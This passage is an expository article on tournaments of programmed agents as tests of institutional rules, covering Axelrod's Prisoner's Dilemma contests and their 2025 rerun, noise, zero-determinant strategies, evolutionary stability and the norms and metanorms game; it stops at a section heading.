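# Tournaments as tests of institutional rules for self-interested AI agents

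## How a tournament of programmed agents works

A tournament of programmed agents is a way to study how self-interested players fare under a given set of rules. An organiser fixes a game and a scoring rule, outsiders submit programs, and the programs play each other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the method famous. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) described a contest among programs submitted mostly by experts in game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. Researchers have since held tournaments in auctions, supply chains, market design, negotiation and the board game Diplomacy, and the players in many of the newer ones are language models.

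An entrant is a program, or a prompt that steers a language model, submitted by an outsider. Its goal is to score as high as it can, and the other entrants it meets are its field. Outsiders have no obligation to the organiser, so they will look for loopholes in the rules. This is much of what makes the method useful to anyone writing rules for AI agents with many different owners.

### Why invite outsiders

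A theorist can sometimes do without a tournament by writing a game down as equations and proving what rational players would do. But *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) notes that full formal models have proved feasible only for artificial games, such as board and card games, and for highly simplified versions of real ones. Even the continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can make or accept an offer at any moment, roughly as on a stock exchange, is too complex to model fully. A trader would have to work out its best offer at each moment from the whole history of offers and the time left.

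Because of that difficulty, economists turned to laboratory experiments. Niu, Cai and colleagues, in *What the 2007 TAC Market Design Game Tells Us*, recount how Vernon Smith's experiments showed that such auctions, with a handful of human traders, settle quickly near the outcome that theory predicts. Software traders later produced similar results. A program has a large advantage over a person as an experimental subject because it is a complete plan that anyone can run again. When Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, wanted to know how much luck there had been in a contest from 1980, they ran the surviving code 25,000 times, which would have been impossible with the people who wrote it. However, a tournament records what an author thought of beforehand, not what the same person would do under pressure with money at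 stake.

A researcher could also write all the agents alone, as many do. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, criticise modellers who do this because they tend to test a new strategy against a few hand-picked opponents and then declare it the best. An open call brings in ideas that the organiser would not have had. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, offered €25,000 in prize money and received 51 entries from people including anthropologists, engineers, journalists and a group of school pupils. One modeller could in principle have written all 51 programs, but that seems unlikely. Each entry controlled simulated individuals who could discover a technique, copy one, refine one they already had, or use one to earn a payoff. Refining always made a technique more valuable,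 but it was generally not worthwhile, because individuals earned nothing in rounds they spent learning or refining. The successful entries kept such rounds few.

Outsiders are not a representative sample of anything, though. A field consists of whoever heard about the contest and found the time.

### Rules, exploits and enforcement

An institutional rule sets who may act, what they see, in what order they move, how actions become outcomes, or what carries a penalty. One example is the English Premier League's points system, which gives a football team three points for a win and one for a draw. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) explains that the league introduced this system to discourage draws. The two teams get two points in total if they draw, compared with three if one of them wins.

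Rules about information can matter as much as rules about scoring. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies that could not know the length of a match, carry anything over from one match to the next, observe other matches, identify an opponent or inspect its workings. Lifting any of these restrictions changes how entrants can play. For example, entrants that can watch other matches can punish an opponent for cheating someone else, and entrants that can identify each other can play as a team.

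An exploit is a strategy that the rules allow but that gains from a flaw in them, contrary to the designers' purpose. If a shop limits a discount to two items per purchase so that the stock reaches more customers, a shopper can exploit the rule by making five separate purchases. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues analyse a tournament example in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*. The contest's pricing formula made parts cheapest on the opening day, so entrants rushed to order them then.

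Emergent enforcement is punishment or deterrence by the players themselves, without help from the organiser. For example, most bus queues have no guard, but most people don't push in because they expect the people behind them to complain.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Tournament organisers have most often used a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

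A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its score from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium therefore need not be good for anyone, and people do not always end up in one. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes the prediction of universal defection as sharply at odds with the cooperation researchers observe in human societies and among animals.

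Repeating the game changes the players' incentives, because each can respond to what the other did earlier. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is the simplest form of emergent enforcement, because an opponent that defects loses Tit for Tat's cooperation in the next round and regains it by cooperating again.

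### A tournament small enough to work by hand

For example, a tournament might have three entrants: Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat. It is a round robin, so every entrant plays every other, and in this case each also plays a copy of itself. Each match lasts 10 rounds. The entrant with the most points across all its matches wins.

Most of the matches are easy to score. Two entrants that cooperate throughout get 30 points each. Always Defect gets 50 points against Always Cooperate, which gets none, and 10 against a copy of itself. Against Tit for Tat, it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Tit for Tat gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the others, for a total of 9.

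| Points earned by | against Always Cooperate | against Always Defect | against Tit for Tat | Total | Total after a second Tit for Tat joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Always Defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 74 | 88 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 | 99 |

Always Defect wins with 74 points. If one more person submits Tit for Tat, everyone plays one extra match, which gives 30 points to Always Cooperate and to each Tit for Tat but only 14 to Always Defect. With the same code and under the same rules, Always Defect drops to last place, behind even Always Cooperate, which it beat 50 to 0.

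The rules affect the result just as much. If the organiser drops the matches between each program and its own copy, Always Defect wins the three-entrant field by 64 to 39. It still wins by 78 to 69 after a second Tit for Tat joins, and loses the lead only when a third does. Longer matches don't change the winner in the three-entrant field. With self-matches included, Always Defect earns 7*n* + 4 points over *n* rounds and Tit for Tat earns 7*n* − 1, so the margin is five points at any length. If the organiser counts matches won instead of points, Always Defect comes first in both fields because it never loses a match. Tit for Tat cannot win a match, since it never defects more often than its opponent has. When Rapoport and colleagues re-ranked Axelrod's first tournament by matches won, Tit for Tat fell from first place to last.

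So whether an entrant wins depends on the other entrants and the rules as well as its own strategy. "Always Defect beats Tit for Tat" and "Tit for Tat beats Always Defect" are both true of this table, so neither claim means much unless we know who else was playing and how the points were counted.

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports three round-robin tournaments with the same rules but different entrants. In each match, two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate with more trips to a state wins it, and the candidate who wins more states wins the match. No allocation is safe against all others. The first field had 205 human entries, the second mixed human entries with a few from language models, and the third had equal numbers of both. The same allocation won the first two tournaments, so a strong entry can keep winning when the field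 changes. Another rose from ninth to second, tied on points with two others. People hardly changed their entries between tournaments even though they knew the opposition had changed, so they seem to have designed them for the rules rather than for the field.

### From a score table to an empirical game

A ranking uses only the totals, but an analyst can also treat the full table above as a small game, called an empirical game. Each move in this game is an entrant's whole strategy, and the payoffs come from running the entrants against each other, many times if chance plays a part. The analyst can then look for a Nash equilibrium among the strategies.

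This game has two equilibria in which both players use the same entrant. If both use Always Defect, a player who switches to Tit for Tat scores 9 instead of 10. If both use Tit for Tat, a player who switches to Always Defect scores 14 instead of 30. Adding a second copy of Tit for Tat reversed the ranking, but it does not change either equilibrium.

A strategy that nobody submitted can upset a tournament's results. A program that plays Tit for Tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth and last earns 32 points against Tit for Tat, two more than Tit for Tat earns against itself. Another program can then start defecting in round nine, which earns it 30 points against the last-round defector, while a second last-round defector would earn 28. Cooperation then unravels backward from the last round, provided that entrants know which round is last. Wellman and colleagues warn that an empirical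 game usually covers only a fraction of the possible strategies and that its payoffs are estimates.

Their own example is an auction that sells three goods one after another to three bidders. Each bidder offers 30, 50 or 70 percent of what the next good would add to the value of their winnings. They simulated every distinct combination of these strategies 10,000 times. When all three offer 30 percent, each earns 51.5 on average, and a bidder who alone moves up to 50 percent earns 44.2, so the low bids are an equilibrium. A bidder who alone moves to 40 percent, a strategy outside the original three, earns 50.48, so the equilibrium still holds, but the loss from deviating is only about 1, compared with 7.3 for moving to 50 percent.

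*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) applies the same procedure to strategy documents written in plain prose. For every ordered pair, a language model reads both documents and applies the first player's strategy to decide whether that player shares with the other or takes. The paper compiles these decisions into a payoff matrix and looks for its equilibria. The model is part of the rules because it turns strategies into outcomes, so a different model might produce a different game. To check this, the paper has GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rejudge the pool that Claude Opus 4.6 judged first.

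Replicator dynamics models how a population might reach an equilibrium. Strategies that score above the average become more common in the next generation. In this example, the three entrants each start with a third of the population, individuals are paired at random, and each strategy's share is multiplied every generation by its score relative to the average. Always Defect grows at first, reaching 41 percent after four generations, but it then shrinks because it has driven down Always Cooperate, the only strategy it scores well against. Tit for Tat overtakes it in the fifth generation and ends up with about 86 percent of the population, with Always Cooperate making up the rest. The outcome also depends on the starting shares. In a population of only Always Defect and Tit for Tat, Tit for Tat spreads if it starts with more than one seventeenth of the population and dies out if it starts with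 less.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deviation Ratings* that a good rating should ignore duplicate entrants, and they prove that theirs does, for any number of players and even when one side's gain is not the other's loss. Average scores and Elo, the rating system familiar from chess, do not ignore copies. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) found that adding copies generally increased the errors of the ranking methods it compared. The case for ignoring copies is strong on a public leaderboard, where anyone could otherwise tilt the result by entering many of them. It is weaker when the field stands for a population. If a thousand firms deploy the same agent, other agents will meet it a thousand times as often, and a method that ignores the copies leaves out the effect one wanted to study.

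Niu and colleagues, who helped to run a market-design contest, admit that the contest itself teaches rather little. They see its value in the strategies it leaves for later analysis. Glynatsi and colleagues took that approach about as far as anyone has. They ran 45,600 tournaments with varying match lengths and error rates, each with a field of 3 to 195 strategies drawn at random from a library of 195. No strategy did well everywhere. Strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the rest of their field, so an author who wants to use this finding has to guess who else will enter.

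## Axelrod's repeated dilemma tournaments of 1980 and their 2025 rerun

Axelrod thought that existing research gave too little practical help to someone playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so he asked people who had published on such games to send him programs. Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists sent fourteen, and he added a fifteenth, Random, which cooperates half the time. Each program played all the others and a copy of itself for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every match lasted 200 rounds, which the entrants knew in advance, and total points decided the ranking. Two programs that always cooperated would each get 600 points in a match, and two that always defected would each get 200.

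Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, came first with an average of 504 points. It was the simplest program in the contest. The top eight entries were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that never defected first, or at least not until the last two rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others averaged 401.

### Winning without outscoring anyone

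Tit for Tat never finishes a match ahead of its opponent, but it never trails by more than 5 points, however long the match. An opponent that defects against it takes a 5-point lead. To do so again, the opponent must first cooperate while Tit for Tat is retaliating, which gives the 5 points back. In the score table that Amnon Rapoport and colleagues reprint, Tit for Tat's heaviest defeats are by 5 points, including a 225 to 230 loss to Joss, a program that played Tit for Tat but defected without provocation about one time in ten.

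A narrow loss is no use if both scores are terrible, as they were in that match. Tit for Tat came first because it also scored well against programs that held most other entries to low scores. The most important of these was Downing, which kept estimating how likely its opponent was to cooperate after Downing cooperated and after it defected, and cooperated only if its own moves seemed to make a difference. It initially assumed that they made none, so it opened every match with two defections. Tit for Tat's replies were so regular that Downing's estimates soon favoured cooperation, and both programs finished with 597 points. Six of the other seven nice entries scored between 158 and 309 points against Downing.

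A different set of entries could easily have produced a different winner. Axelrod had sent prospective entrants a sample program, Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. It would have won if anyone had submitted it.

### A last round that everyone could see coming

Players have a reason to defect in a known last round because nobody can retaliate afterwards, as in the ten-round example earlier. The entries that came second and sixth defected in rounds 199 and 200. Against Tit for Tat, they earned 5 points and then 1, the same total of 6 they would have earned by cooperating in both rounds. Tit for Tat earned 5 points fewer than it would have if they had cooperated.

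These few points, which hardly mattered in a field with many hostile programs, matter a great deal once those programs are gone. When Rapoport and colleagues matched the top eight entries against each other, the original sixth-place entry came first, the second-place entry stayed second, and Tit for Tat tied for last. They also tried a two-stage format, dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sending each group's winner to a final. The original second-place entry won 30.0 percent of these contests, the sixth-place entry 24.8 percent, and Tit for Tat 11.0 percent.

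### The second tournament

For the next contest, Axelrod didn't tell entrants how long matches would last, only that each round had a 0.346 percent chance of being the last, which gives a match an even chance of going beyond 200 rounds. In practice, he drew five lengths beforehand and used the same five for every pair. He reported only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308), but he also gave the average as 151, from which Knight and colleagues infer that the fifth was 156.

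When the ending is uncertain, the value of defecting depends on *w*, the chance that another round follows. A player who defects once against Tit for Tat and then returns to cooperating gets 5 points now and 0 in the next round, if there is one. Cooperating in both rounds earns 3 points in each. Defecting once is worthwhile only if 5 is greater than 3 + 3*w*, which means *w* must be below two thirds. Under Axelrod's rule, *w* was 0.99654.

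*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on a second tournament with 62 entrants from six countries, including professors and a ten-year-old hobbyist. The program Random brought the field to 63. All the entrants had the results of the first tournament. Anyone could enter Tit for Tat again, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again.

Many of the others had concluded that forgiving programs do well. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats, which would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. Other entrants had seen that they could gain by exploiting forgiving programs. One such program, Tester, defects in the first round and cooperates if the opponent ever retaliates. Otherwise it soon starts defecting every other round. Tit for Two Tats never punishes it, because it never defects twice in a row. But Tester came 46th,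 since it lost more to programs that retaliated than it gained from those that didn't.

Fourteen of the top fifteen entries were nice. The exception, Harrington, came eighth by exploiting weak programs. To test how long that could last, Axelrod simulated later generations using the replicator dynamics described earlier. Harrington spread for about 200 generations, but by then the programs it exploited were dying out. By generation 1,000 it was extinct too, while Tit for Tat was the most common program and still growing fastest.

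Axelrod concluded that successful play is nice, provocable (it retaliates when its partner defects), forgiving (it can return to cooperation afterwards), non-envious (it does not try to outscore its partner), and simple enough for its partner to understand.

### Running the old code again

In 2015 Knight asked Axelrod whether any of the source code still existed. The code from the first tournament was lost, but the Fortran code for the entries to the second was online. The final version of the program that had run the contest was missing. Knight and colleagues got the entries to compile on modern machines, connected them to a current Python library without rewriting them, and played the tournament 25,000 times with the five original match lengths.

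| Entry | Rank in 1980 | Rank in the rerun | Average points per round | Share of reruns won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 2.878 | 63.2% |
| Champion | 2 | 12 | 2.791 | 0% |
| Borufsen | 3 | 2 | 2.861 | 31.4% |
| Cave | 4 | 4 | 2.826 | 0% |
| Adams | 5 | 3 | 2.826 | 0.4% |
| Harrington | 8 | 5 | 2.826 | 2.3% |

Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of the runs, so with the same programs and rules there was more than a one in three chance of a different winner in 1980. The most likely alternative was Otto Borufsen's entry, which plays much like Tit for Tat but has extra rules for escaping from a run of mutual or alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the opponent seems random or mostly hostile. If it had won, people might have taken the tournament as evidence for keeping careful track of an opponent's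 moves rather than for simplicity.

Most entries moved by no more than three places. The big exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. After round 25, the program should defect only when the opponent has just defected and has cooperated less than 60 percent of the time, and then only with some probability. The surviving code counts the opponent's cooperative moves but never resets the count at the start of a match. Moves counted in earlier matches can therefore make an opponent look more cooperative than it is, so the program retaliates too little.

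Knight and colleagues corrected the error for their rerun. They cannot tell whether it affected the original result, because it would have had no effect if Axelrod ran each match separately. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the program's second place in 1980, since the corrected version beat the rerun's second- and third-placed entries in only one of the 25,000 runs. They suggest that Axelrod may have used a modified version of the code, since lost, or that an old compiler may have treated the code differently.

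In the rerun, programs cooperated in 75 percent of rounds on average, and only those in the bottom 14 percent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. This isn't surprising, since the entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won and many had designed their programs to get along with it. When Knight and colleagues added between one and four newer strategies to the field, in every possible combination from a pool of 209, Tit for Tat still won between 61 and 85 percent of the resulting tournaments. This is limited evidence of Tit for Tat's strength, because even with four newcomers, 63 of the 67 players were original programs. Knight and colleagues take the result as evidence that the field suited Tit for Tat unusually well, and conclude that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

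### When moves go wrong

Neither of Axelrod's tournaments had noise, a small chance that an intended move is reversed. Noise is particularly bad for Tit for Tat when it plays a copy of itself. If one copy defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points a round each. Another accident can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection at 1 point each. With 1 percent noise, one of the two copies has a move reversed about once every 50 rounds. Over a match of 151 rounds, the expected score is about 2.5 points a round each, compared with 3 without noise.

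When Knight and colleagues added 1 percent noise to the second tournament, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and the ranking changed considerably. Borufsen's entry dropped to tenth, still ahead of Tit for Tat. The new winner cooperated in 61 percent of rounds, a little less than the field, while Tit for Tat cooperated in 70 percent. Knight and colleagues point out that the test is not quite fair, because many authors would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned noise.

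Two well-known strategies fix this problem. Generous Tit for Tat ignores some defections, about a third of them in the version that Knight and colleagues used, so a feud between two copies soon ends. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If one of two copies defects by accident, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the accident. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that it did unexpectedly well in simulated evolution with mutation. Its weakness is that it cooperates with Always Defect every other round, however often it has been cheated. With the usual payoffs, Always Defect then averages 3 points a round, as much as it could have earned from mutual cooperation.

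### A field of 272

Knight and colleagues also combined the 63 original entries with all 209 newer strategies in one of the largest tournaments of this game so far. Machine-learning methods produced eleven of the top fifteen strategies, including the winner, which averaged 2.802 points a round. The best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th, ahead of Tit for Tat. The leading strategies cooperated readily with each other and exploited weaker ones.

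These trained strategies had an advantage, however, because their designers had trained them against an earlier version of the same library, which included many of their opponents. We should expect them to do less well against unfamiliar strategies. The older programs did somewhat better when moves could go wrong. The best of them came fifth in the large field with 1 percent noise and third with 5 percent. Some of the elaborate programs that finished in the middle of the table in 1980 seem to have had safeguards that were of no use in that contest.

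### Zero-determinant strategies

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which let one player choose a linear relationship between the two players' long-run average scores and enforce it whatever the opponent does. The player does this by cooperating with a suitable fixed probability after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, ignoring all earlier rounds. The name comes from the matrix algebra in the proof.

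An extortionate version can guarantee, for example, that its user's gain over the mutual-defection score of 1 is twice the opponent's. One way to do this is to cooperate with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being cheated, 1/3 after cheating the opponent, and 0 after mutual defection. Against Always Cooperate, this earns 3.5 points a round and leaves the opponent with 2.25. Whenever the opponent raises its own score, it raises the extortioner's by twice as much. But when two extortioners meet, each must gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both score 1 point a round.

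This is a serious handicap in a population, where a successful strategy increasingly meets itself. Yandell, in *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports a study in which the selfish strategy failed as the population evolved. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise note that extortion can help cooperation start but is never the final outcome of evolution.

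Knight and colleagues tested these strategies by adding them to Axelrod's second tournament, along with the rest of the field from a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin had organised around them. The zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking, but one, ZD-GTFT-2, came first with 2.834 points a round. This generous strategy falls short of the mutual-cooperation score of 3 by twice as much as its opponent does, so in the long run it never outscores an opponent. Borufsen's entry was second, Generous Tit for Tat third and Tit for Tat fourth, and no extortionate strategy reached the top fifteen. The Axelrod library's *Overview of strategies* explains that the original tournament's details were unclear and that the library's developers had to make reasonable guesses about many of the entries, so the exact order is somewhat uncertain.

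### No strategy is safe for good

A tournament ranks only the programs entered in it, so it doesn't show whether any strategy could withstand all possible newcomers. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it outperforms any mutant that appears in small enough numbers. Axelrod's analysis had suggested that reciprocal strategies could be stable in this way. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy can be if it never chooses at random.

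Mutants that do no harm themselves can open a population of Tit for Tat to invasion. A few players who always cooperate will do exactly as well as everyone else, because nobody ever defects, so their numbers can drift upward by chance. With the ten-round scores from the worked example, Always Defect cannot invade Tit for Tat directly, but it can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, and they report a proof that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is open to one when the game is likely to last long enough.

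A population of Always Defect can also be invaded. It cannot keep out Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent's previous move, because the two strategies defect against each other in every round. Once Suspicious Tit for Tat is common enough, a strategy that opens with two cooperative moves can invade, since it loses only the first round to Suspicious Tit for Tat and gets full cooperation from then on.

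García and van Veelen checked the theory with simulated populations of up to 1,024 players, in which mutation could produce strategies of any complexity. The populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Cleverer players would not end these cycles, because the theory already allows for strategies of any sophistication. García and van Veelen think the amount of cooperation depends more on which new strategies tend to appear. Axelrod's simulation could not produce new strategies, which helps explain why Tit for Tat looked so secure after 1,000 generations.

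Mistakes can make a strategy more stable. Boyd showed in a later paper, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Mistakes expose differences between strategies that would otherwise play identically. If Always Defect cooperates by mistake, for example, Suspicious Tit for Tat cooperates in reply and loses points, so it can no longer spread by drift. Always Defect and a modified Tit for Tat both meet Boyd's conditions. Ordinary Tit for Tat does not, because after a mistake a player facing it does better to forgive than to keep retaliating.

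### Which of Axelrod's lessons survive

Provocability has held up best. Tit for Two Tats lost its advantage as soon as someone wrote a program to exploit it, and in the theory, players who never retaliate are the ones who let defectors in. How much to retaliate depends on the rules. Knight and colleagues endorse the advice of an earlier study by Glynatsi, Knight and Harper to punish promptly in short matches and be generous when there is noise. Forgiveness has therefore held up too, and it matters more in a noisy game than it did in Axelrod's.

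Niceness needs more favourable conditions. The same advice recommends it when there is no noise or when matches are long. Niceness also depends on players not knowing which round is last. It can break down easily, as in the first tournament, where two of the eight nice entries were nice for only 198 rounds.

The case against envy, or trying to outscore a partner, is weaker than Axelrod believed. Envy is a mistake when most partners retaliate, as they did in 1980, but the leaders of the 272-strategy field gained from exploiting weak opponents, and Glynatsi and colleagues recommend being "a little envious." Harrington's extinction suggests that such gains run out as the victims disappear, though a steady supply of naive newcomers could sustain an exploiter indefinitely.

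Of the lessons drawn from the original tournament, simplicity now has the least support. Complicated strategies lead the large tournament, and Borufsen's came close to winning the original one. But Tit for Tat's regularity helped it against Downing, which estimated how its opponent would respond, so being predictable is still an advantage against players that do this.

All of this advice is for two-player matches, in which only the victim of a defection can punish it. In Axelrod's 1986 norms game, bystanders can punish defections too.

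## Punishment by bystanders in the norms game of 1986

Tit for Tat protects only its user, so it is little help when misconduct slightly harms many people. *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (Axelrod, 1986) examined when bystanders will punish such behaviour at a loss to themselves. Axelrod treated a norm as a matter of degree, existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise.

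Axelrod gave simulated players random strategies and let the successful ones multiply, rather than inviting people to submit programs as he had for his earlier tournaments. The model therefore tests which strategies spread under a set of rules, but not how clever outsiders would exploit those rules.

### How the game works

Twenty players each get one chance per round to defect, which could represent cheating in an exam. Each chance has a new random number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given other player will see the defection. The player knows *S* before deciding.

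A strategy consists of two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each with eight possible values evenly spaced from 0 to 1. A player defects when its boldness is higher than *S*. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen.

A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 players loses 1. Each time a defector is punished, it loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. If nobody defects, everyone scores 0. If everybody always defects and nobody punishes, each player gains 3 points a round from its own defection and loses 19 from the others', a net loss of 16.

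After four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Players whose scores are at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations can change a copy's traits. Axelrod did not explain how he kept the population at exactly 20, so Galan and Izquierdo (2005) added or removed players at random when they rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

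### When defection stops paying

Each of the 19 other players sees a defection with probability *S* and then punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. If their average vengefulness is *V*, the defector expects to lose 19 × 9 × *S* × *V* points, or 171*SV*. Defecting lowers a player's expected score once this loss exceeds the 3 points gained, which happens when *SV* is above 3/171, or about 0.018.

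Defection can lose points on average even when vengefulness is low. If everyone is fully vengeful, a defection loses points on average even if each bystander has only a 2 percent chance of seeing it. If average vengefulness is only one seventh, it does so once that chance passes about 12 percent.

But survival depends on a player's score relative to the others', which makes defection slightly more attractive. A defector gains 4 points on each rival, 3 from its own payoff and 1 from the rival's loss. A rival that punishes loses another 2 points. The break-even point for getting ahead is therefore 4/169, or about 0.024.

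The starting strategies are random, so their average vengefulness is about one half. A player with maximum boldness then gains 3 points a round from defecting and loses about 43 to punishment. Bold players therefore do very badly at this stage, and boldness soon becomes rare.

### Why vengefulness erodes

Punishers lose points too. In that same starting population, a fully vengeful player loses about 7 points a round by punishing the defections it sees. A player with no vengefulness avoids this loss and benefits just as much when punishment makes defectors rarer. Economists call it second-order free-riding when a player benefits from enforcement but leaves it to others. Ordinary free-riding is defecting while others cooperate.

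Vengeful players lose fewer points by punishing as defections become rarer, but the loss disappears only when defections stop altogether. As long as some continue, less vengeful players tend to leave more copies, until there is so little punishment that boldness becomes an advantage again.

Recovering from that point is very hard. Suppose that all 20 players always defect and only one of them punishes. This avenger sees about half of the 19 other defections and loses 19 points a round by punishing them, which brings its score to −35. The players it punishes score about −20.5. Punishment lowers their scores, but the avenger dies out because its own score is lower still.

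Galan and Izquierdo found an exception when only two players in the group ever defect and nobody punishes. Either of the two can then take sole first place by starting to punish the other, because each punishment lowers its own score by 2 points and its rival's by 9. Punishment can therefore help a player get ahead of a competitor, whether or not it supports the norm.

Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three quite different ways, but he concluded that a population would spend most of its time with high boldness and low vengefulness, which means the norm has collapsed.

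### Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod's proposed remedy was a metanorm, a norm about how people treat violations of another norm. Here it means punishing players who see a defection and do not punish it. Each of the 18 remaining players has the same chance *S* of noticing this failure, and a player who notices it punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. As before, the target loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

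A bystander that ignores a defection now saves 2 points but expects to lose 18 × 9 × *S* × *V*, or 162*SV*. It does better to punish whenever *SV* is above 1/81, or about 0.012. In a fully vengeful population, a bystander that ignores a defection with a 10 percent chance of detection loses an average of 16.2 points to punishment.

Axelrod also ran this version five times, each for 100 generations, and the norm took hold every time. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

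This result depends on Axelrod's use of a single trait for both kinds of punishment, which means that no player can punish defectors while sparing those who ignore them. Without this link, players should free-ride on the punishment of non-punishers, because a player who punishes a non-punisher also loses 2 points and nobody is punished for failing to do so. Galan and Izquierdo think it unlikely that the norm could last in that case, because players who obeyed it without enforcing it would do better than the enforcers.

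### A million generations

Galan and Izquierdo ran each version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm collapsed in almost every run, as Axelrod had predicted from much weaker evidence. With the metanorm, the norm was in place after 100 generations in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed given enough time.

The norm becomes vulnerable when it is working well, because if nobody defects, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score and can drift downward by chance. If vengefulness has drifted far enough by the time a bold mutant appears, the mutant prospers. Very cautious defectors cause a similar problem. They defect only when *S* is tiny, so a bystander that ignores them is unlikely to be caught. At a 1 percent chance of detection, the bystander expects to lose at most 1.62 points by doing nothing, less than the 2 points it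 would lose by punishing.

In the long run, the share of time that a population spends in each state doesn't depend on where it began either. This is because mutation can turn any population into any other in a single step, as *Axelrod's metanorms models*, an online appendix on the mathematics, explains. Without mutation, a population in which everyone had the same strategy would stay that way forever, so the starting point would matter a great deal.

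Galan and Izquierdo then varied the metanorm version, running each variation 1,000 times for up to 200,000 generations.

| Change to Axelrod's metanorm version | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutation ten times rarer | It collapsed much sooner and recovered less often |
| Cost and penalty ten times smaller when the target is a non-punisher | It collapsed quickly |
| Reward for defecting raised from 3 to 10 | It held in almost every run |
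| Players reproduce by outscoring a randomly chosen rival | It collapsed quickly, and almost always in the long run |

The second change is arguably more realistic than the original. Galan and Izquierdo quote an earlier observation that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom grumble at colleagues for not complaining. With the smaller penalty, ignoring a defection is worse than punishing it only when *S* times *V* exceeds about 0.12. In a fully vengeful population, defectors gain an advantage only when *S* is below about 0.024, where defections are too hard to see for the metanorm to work. Axelrod's own penalties were much larger. A player could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, and could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish.

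A larger reward for defecting protects the norm because defectors then take bigger risks, up to an *S* of about 0.065 in a fully vengeful population. Bystanders see more defections, other players catch more of the bystanders who ignore them, and vengefulness stays high. A norm that people regularly test may therefore last longer than one they rarely break, though this too depends on the link between the two kinds of punishment.

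From a favourable start, metanorms can prevent defection for the first hundred generations but not in the long run, at least with Axelrod's parameter values. Even the short-run result depends on how players reproduce. Axelrod's pessimistic conclusion about punishment without metanorms still holds. Galan and Izquierdo don't blame him for missing the other results, since nobody in 1986 had the computing power to find them.

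Galan and Izquierdo point out that the model doesn't fix how long a generation lasts, in answer to the possible objection that no real society keeps the same rules for a million generations. If software agents copied their most successful peers every hour, 100 generations would take about four days and a million would take 114 years. Someone who checked after four days would probably find the norm in place and could easily miss a collapse years later.

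### Who can see whom

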